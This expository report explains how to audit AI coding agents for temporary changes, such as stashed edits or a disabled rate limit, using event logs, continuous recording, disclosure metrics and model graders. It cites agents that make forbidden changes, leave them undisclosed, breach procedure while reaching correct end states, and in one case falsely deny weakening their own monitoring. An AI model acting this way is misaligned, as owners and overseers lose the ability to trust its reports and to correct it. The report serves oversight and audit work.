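In the running example, suppose an auditor compares the project and the server at noon with their state that afternoon, after the developer has deleted the backup stash. The developer's seven files match, the rate limit is 100 and the second test runs, so the auditor correctly finds no difference. The auditor needs an event log to learn that, in between, the morning's edits were missing for eight minutes and the server had no rate limit for four minutes.

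A more thorough comparison sometimes finds traces of an undone change. When Waghmare and Sufi checked whether an agent had restored a Git project, they compared the files, the staging area, the latest commit and any pending merge. They didn't compare Git's local history of earlier positions (the reflog), its unused stored objects or some timestamps, any of which may hold traces of a stash. In SQLite, the counter that numbers new rows may not go back down when a test row is deleted, so the next row gets a higher number than it otherwise would. Such traces can support an investigation, but an auditor can't rely on them, because Git eventually deletes old ones and many changes leave none.

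### What final checks miss

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ProductWebBench*, measured the problem in agents that edit websites. They gave 13 models their requirements in stages, and once a site passed the checks for one stage, they repeated those checks at every later checkpoint. In 674 runs on existing sites, the agent delivered everything requested, but in 73 of these it broke something that had worked earlier in the same run. In 38 of those 73, the finished site passed all the main checks, so an auditor who looked only at the finished site would have seen no problem in about half of the runs with a break.

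The agents in that study broke things by accident and later repaired them, so the figure doesn't estimate how often planned temporary changes go unnoticed. The figure is a minimum even for accidental breaks, because the researchers couldn't see breaks that began and ended between two checkpoints.

Other studies compare the result of a task with how the agent reached it. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses "corrupt success" for a correct final state that an agent reaches by breaking mandatory rules. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 customer-service runs with perfect scores for the final database and message, and found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of them. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, and some breaches were trivial, such as writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software,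 grading only the final reply overstated the success rates of four systems by 10.5 to 11 percentage points, compared with also checking their actions and the resulting data.

### Four kinds of record

Four records can show a change that the agent has since undone. Each covers a different part of the running example:

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log of tool calls | The stash and restore commands, the login to the server, and the time of each | What a script did after the agent started it |
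| Operating-system events | The programs the agent started and the files they opened | Machines without the recorder, and usually the old and new values |
| Database log | Each write to the data, often with the old and new values | Files and settings outside the database, and usually who read the data |
| The service's own audit trail | Changes to the rate limit, whichever machine they came from | The agent's reason, and anything on the developer's machine |

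The harness writes the log of tool calls. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out, the agent doesn't compose this log, so an auditor can use it to check the agent's own account. The log is also the easiest record to connect with the developer's request, because both belong to the same session.

Records of operating-system events can show what happened after a tool call. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that works outside the agent's code. It follows every program the agent starts, including any that those programs start, and logs events such as opening a file or a network connection. It also captures the messages between the agent and its model, and links each response to the events that follow within a fraction of a second. In tests with Claude Code on three programming tasks, recording slowed the work by 2.9% on average. The researchers ran each task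 only three times with the recorder and three times without, but the result suggests that the slowdown is a weak objection to this kind of log.

Records of tool calls and file events may not include a file's contents before and after a change. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) recommends recording the state of the project around each action, including staged and newly created files, because a plain `git diff` misses some of them. Snapshots taken between actions miss any change that a single action makes and undoes, so the auditor also needs file events. The study also recommends putting tool calls and file events in a single sequence.

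Auditors of ordinary systems need the same thing. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces NIST's requirements for audit records, which must establish what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. These requirements apply to all three of FedRAMP's classes of service, but only one class must also have a single trail with matching times across systems. Without matching times, the auditor might be unable to tell whether the agent's login at 12:03 caused the change to the rate limit. And if the agent logs in with the developer's account, the server's trail may name only the developer.

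*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording the instruction behind an action, the permissions in force at the time, and whether anybody approved it. With these records, an auditor can tell whether the server team agreed to switch off a rate limit or the agent switched it off without asking.

### Periodic checks and continuous recording

Many organisations look for unauthorised changes by comparing important files with saved copies at set intervals. The payment card industry's security standard, reproduced by WithPCI, requires critical files to be compared at least once a week. FedRAMP requires checks at least once a month for a similar NIST control, and also after events that affect security, according to myctrl.tools' *SI-7(1) Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*.

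These intervals suit changes that stay in place, such as malicious code that an intruder has installed. They are much too long for an agent's temporary changes. If a change lasts *d* minutes and checks come every *T* minutes, the chance that a check falls during the change is

P = d / T

as long as *d* is no longer than *T* and the change starts at a random time relative to the checks. With hourly checks, an auditor has a chance of 4/60, or about 7%, of seeing the rate limit off. If the agent makes twenty such changes at unrelated times, the chance that every one goes unseen is (56/60)²⁰, or about 25%.

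| Time between checks | Chance of seeing one four-minute change | Chance of missing all twenty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 minutes or less | 100% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 80% | Almost zero |
| 1 hour | 7% | 25% |
| 1 day | 0.3% | 95% |
| 1 week | 0.04% | 99% |

Even an hourly auditor who sees any of the twenty changes will see only one or two on average. That may be enough to show that the agent changes the limit, but it isn't enough to measure how often the agent restores the limit or tells anyone.

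Continuous recording catches temporary changes because it stores each change when it happens. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers both continuous and daily recording in its AWS Config tool. According to AWS's *RecordingMode*, continuous recording captures every change, while daily recording stores only the latest state, and only if it differs from the last one stored. If an agent changes a setting and restores it within the day, the daily record therefore won't show the change. AWS says the daily record also omits any resource that somebody creates and deletes within 24 hours.

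Daily recording exists partly because continuous recording can be expensive. In cloudonaut's *How to reduce your AWS Config bill for volatile workloads*, starting a one-minute computing job led to four recorded changes. Recording them cost $0.012, 15 times the cost of the job itself, so the article recommends switching to daily recording. An auditor could instead ask for continuous recording of the few settings that other people rely on, such as shared rate limits, alerts and access rules, and accept daily recording for the rest.

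### Scoring an agent from its log

Suppose an auditor examines 200 runs of a coding agent. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The logs show 80 temporary changes, of which the agent fully restored 74. Its closing messages make 66 claims to have made a temporary change, and 60 of these each match a different change in the logs. The auditor can calculate three scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
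| --- | --- | --- |
| Restoration rate: the share of temporary changes the agent fully restored | 74 / 80 | 92.5% |
| Disclosure recall: the share of temporary changes the agent disclosed | 60 / 80 | 75% |
| Disclosure precision: the share of disclosure claims that were true | 60 / 66 | 91% |

The agent failed to mention 20 changes, which lowers its recall. Its precision is lower too, because it made six claims that the logs don't support, such as saying it had stashed and restored edits when it had only read them. An agent could get perfect recall by claiming every possible change in every message, but its precision would be very low.

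Counting the 80 changes is hard because a temporary change is one that the agent intended to undo, and a log doesn't record intentions. If the auditor counted only changes that the agent later reversed, the restoration rate would be 100% by definition. The auditor also has to find changes that the agent meant to reverse and didn't, and the agent's stated plan can help identify them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps in their stated plans, so when a plan includes restoring a setting, the auditor has good reason to check whether the agent restored it. If there is no plan, the auditor can ask whether the task called for a lasting change. For example, a request to explain a failing test doesn't call for permanently removing a server's rate limit.

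The six failed restorations deserve individual attention. If the agent disclosed two of them, the people affected could repair the damage. The other four are the most urgent finding in the audit, because something is still wrong and the agent has told nobody.

Two more measures cover consent. Suppose the agent made or considered 30 temporary changes that required the owner's permission and asked first about 20 of them. It sought consent in 67% of the cases where it should have. If it also sent 12 prompts about changes that needed no permission, 37.5% of its 32 prompts were needless. The auditor has to report both figures, because an agent that asks about everything would score 100% on the first, but its users would soon stop reading the prompts.

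The consent score should include occasions when the owner refused and the agent dropped the idea. For these, the log contains a prompt and an answer but no change. If the auditor started from the list of 80 changes, the agent would get no credit for asking and accepting a refusal.

### Permitted and forbidden changes

Suppose that owners refused four of the agent's 20 requests and agreed to 16. The agent made ten changes without the permission they needed, and 54 that needed none. That gives 70 permitted changes and ten forbidden ones, which look very different when the auditor scores them separately:

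| | Permitted changes | Forbidden changes | All changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Restored | 64 (91%) | 10 (100%) | 74 (92.5%) |
| Disclosed | 58 (83%) | 2 (20%) | 60 (75%) |

The combined disclosure score of 75% doesn't show that the agent disclosed only one in five of its forbidden changes. The score would also rise to 89% if the agent made another 100 permitted changes and disclosed them all, even though eight forbidden changes would still be undisclosed.

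A second problem is that rewarding restoration would make the forbidden changes look like the agent's best work, since the restoration column shows that it undid all of them. The auditor should instead count each forbidden change as a fault in itself (here, ten in 200 runs), then score restoration and disclosure within that group.

Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate. Two disclosures out of ten are consistent with a true disclosure rate for forbidden changes anywhere from about 6% to 51%. For all 80 changes, the range is about 64% to 83%.

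### Choosing which runs to audit

Few organisations can examine every run closely, so the auditor needs a sample. A random sample estimates common behaviour fairly but can easily miss rare events. If an agent pauses a safety alert in one run out of 1,000, a random sample of 200 runs has an 82% chance of including no such run.

The auditor can look harder where a mistake would matter more, and then correct for it. Suppose an agent completed 10,000 runs last month and touched a shared setting in 500 of them. The auditor examines 100 of the 500 and 100 of the other 9,500, and finds forbidden changes in ten runs of the first group and one of the second. The raw rate is 11 in 200, or 5.5%. But each run in the first sample represents five runs, and each in the second represents 95. The estimate for the whole month is

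(10 × 5 + 1 × 95) / 10,000 = 1.45%

Repeated runs of the same task also provide less evidence than they seem to, because an agent that mishandles a task once will probably do so again. Wu and colleagues therefore grouped the runs by task when they calculated their margins of error. Comparisons may also need a large sample. When the researchers told agents not to break unrelated parts of a site, the number of runs in which an agent broke a working feature fell from 12 to 7 out of 99, a difference too small to rule out chance.

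Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and chose at most one report from each. One researcher compared the report with the record, and a second checked the result. If the record couldn't settle whether a claim was true, they marked it unresolved rather than false. An auditor of temporary changes should do the same when part of a log is missing. If the server's log has a ten-minute gap, nobody knows whether the limit changed in that time, so the auditor should mark the period unresolved rather than unchanged.

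### Grading the logs with a model

An ordinary program can do much of this auditing. It can pair each stash command with the command that restores it, measure the time between them, and compare the files before and after. Language models are more useful for deciding whether a sentence in the agent's closing message refers to a particular change. They could also judge whether a change needed permission, but they would need information about who owns each setting and what the owner has allowed.

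The evidence on how reliably AI models check agents' logs is mixed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, judge whether agents' claims had support in their logs, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model found support for 67% of the claims, while the human coder found it for 36%. They agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and the model mostly erred in the agent's favour. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from its verdicts.

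Yang and colleagues got much better results with GPT-6 Astra, but those results depended on the instructions. When they simply asked the model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of its alarms were correct. Their own detector used the same model with a guided set of checks, based on kinds of false claim they had seen before. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Some of its false alarms came from being too strict. In one case, it rejected a claim that installing a package had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards, although the installation normally creates it.

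An auditor who knows a grader's error rates can correct its totals. Suppose about 91% of a grader's alarms are correct and it catches 87% of real cases. If it raises 100 alarms, about 91 are correct, so there are about 105 real cases and the grader has missed about 14. This correction works only if the error rates hold for the auditor's own logs. People should therefore check a random sample of the verdicts, including those where the grader found nothing wrong, and review every case that could lead to serious consequences.

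### Storage, privacy and reviewers' time

Detailed logs grow quickly. In one of the *AgentSight* tests, a single attack on an agent produced 521 events, which the software merged into 37. A team of six agents produced 3,153 events even after merging. An organisation can keep a short record of each change for a long time and delete the raw events sooner. NIST lets each organisation decide how long to keep its logs but expects the period to be long enough for later investigations.

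Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete record of an agent's work may contain passwords, customers' details and a developer's unfinished code, and a manager could use it to monitor how the developer spends the day. NIST has optional controls that limit the personal information in audit records and require legal advice before anyone records whole sessions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends removing sensitive inputs. For many temporary changes, the log can store a hash of a file instead of its contents. A hash is a short code calculated from the contents, and it almost certainly changes if they do. If the hashes from before the stash and after the restoration match, the auditor knows, without reading the edits, that they were restored.

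The log also needs protection from the agent, since one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied weakening its own monitoring. FedRAMP requires providers to protect audit records from unauthorised changes and to alert somebody if logging fails. The payment card standard requires an alert if anyone alters stored logs, according to WithPCI. Keeping the log on a separate system, under an account the agent can't use, also helps protect it.

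Reading the logs takes time as well. The median run in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study had 59 actions, and at that rate 200 runs contain 11,800 actions. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need more than 16 hours. If software first picked out the 80 temporary changes, the reviewer could spend three minutes on each and finish in four hours, though somebody would still have to check that the software hadn't missed any.

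Shorter records save time but lose information. Xu and colleagues found that models that read everything an agent had displayed in the terminal answered 73.6% of questions about its work correctly, about halfway between their scores when they read its reports and when they read the full record. The terminal text was about four times as long as the reports. A reviewer could start with the list of changes and open the full record only where the list and the agent's report disagree.

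Developers may want to check their own agents too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that companies building agents provide audit interfaces for end users, and that organisations deploying agents protect and monitor the logs. For the developer in the running example, the interface could show a short list of what the agent changed, when it restored each item, and whether the result matched the original. The server team would need a similar list for its own settings, because it has no access to the developer's session.
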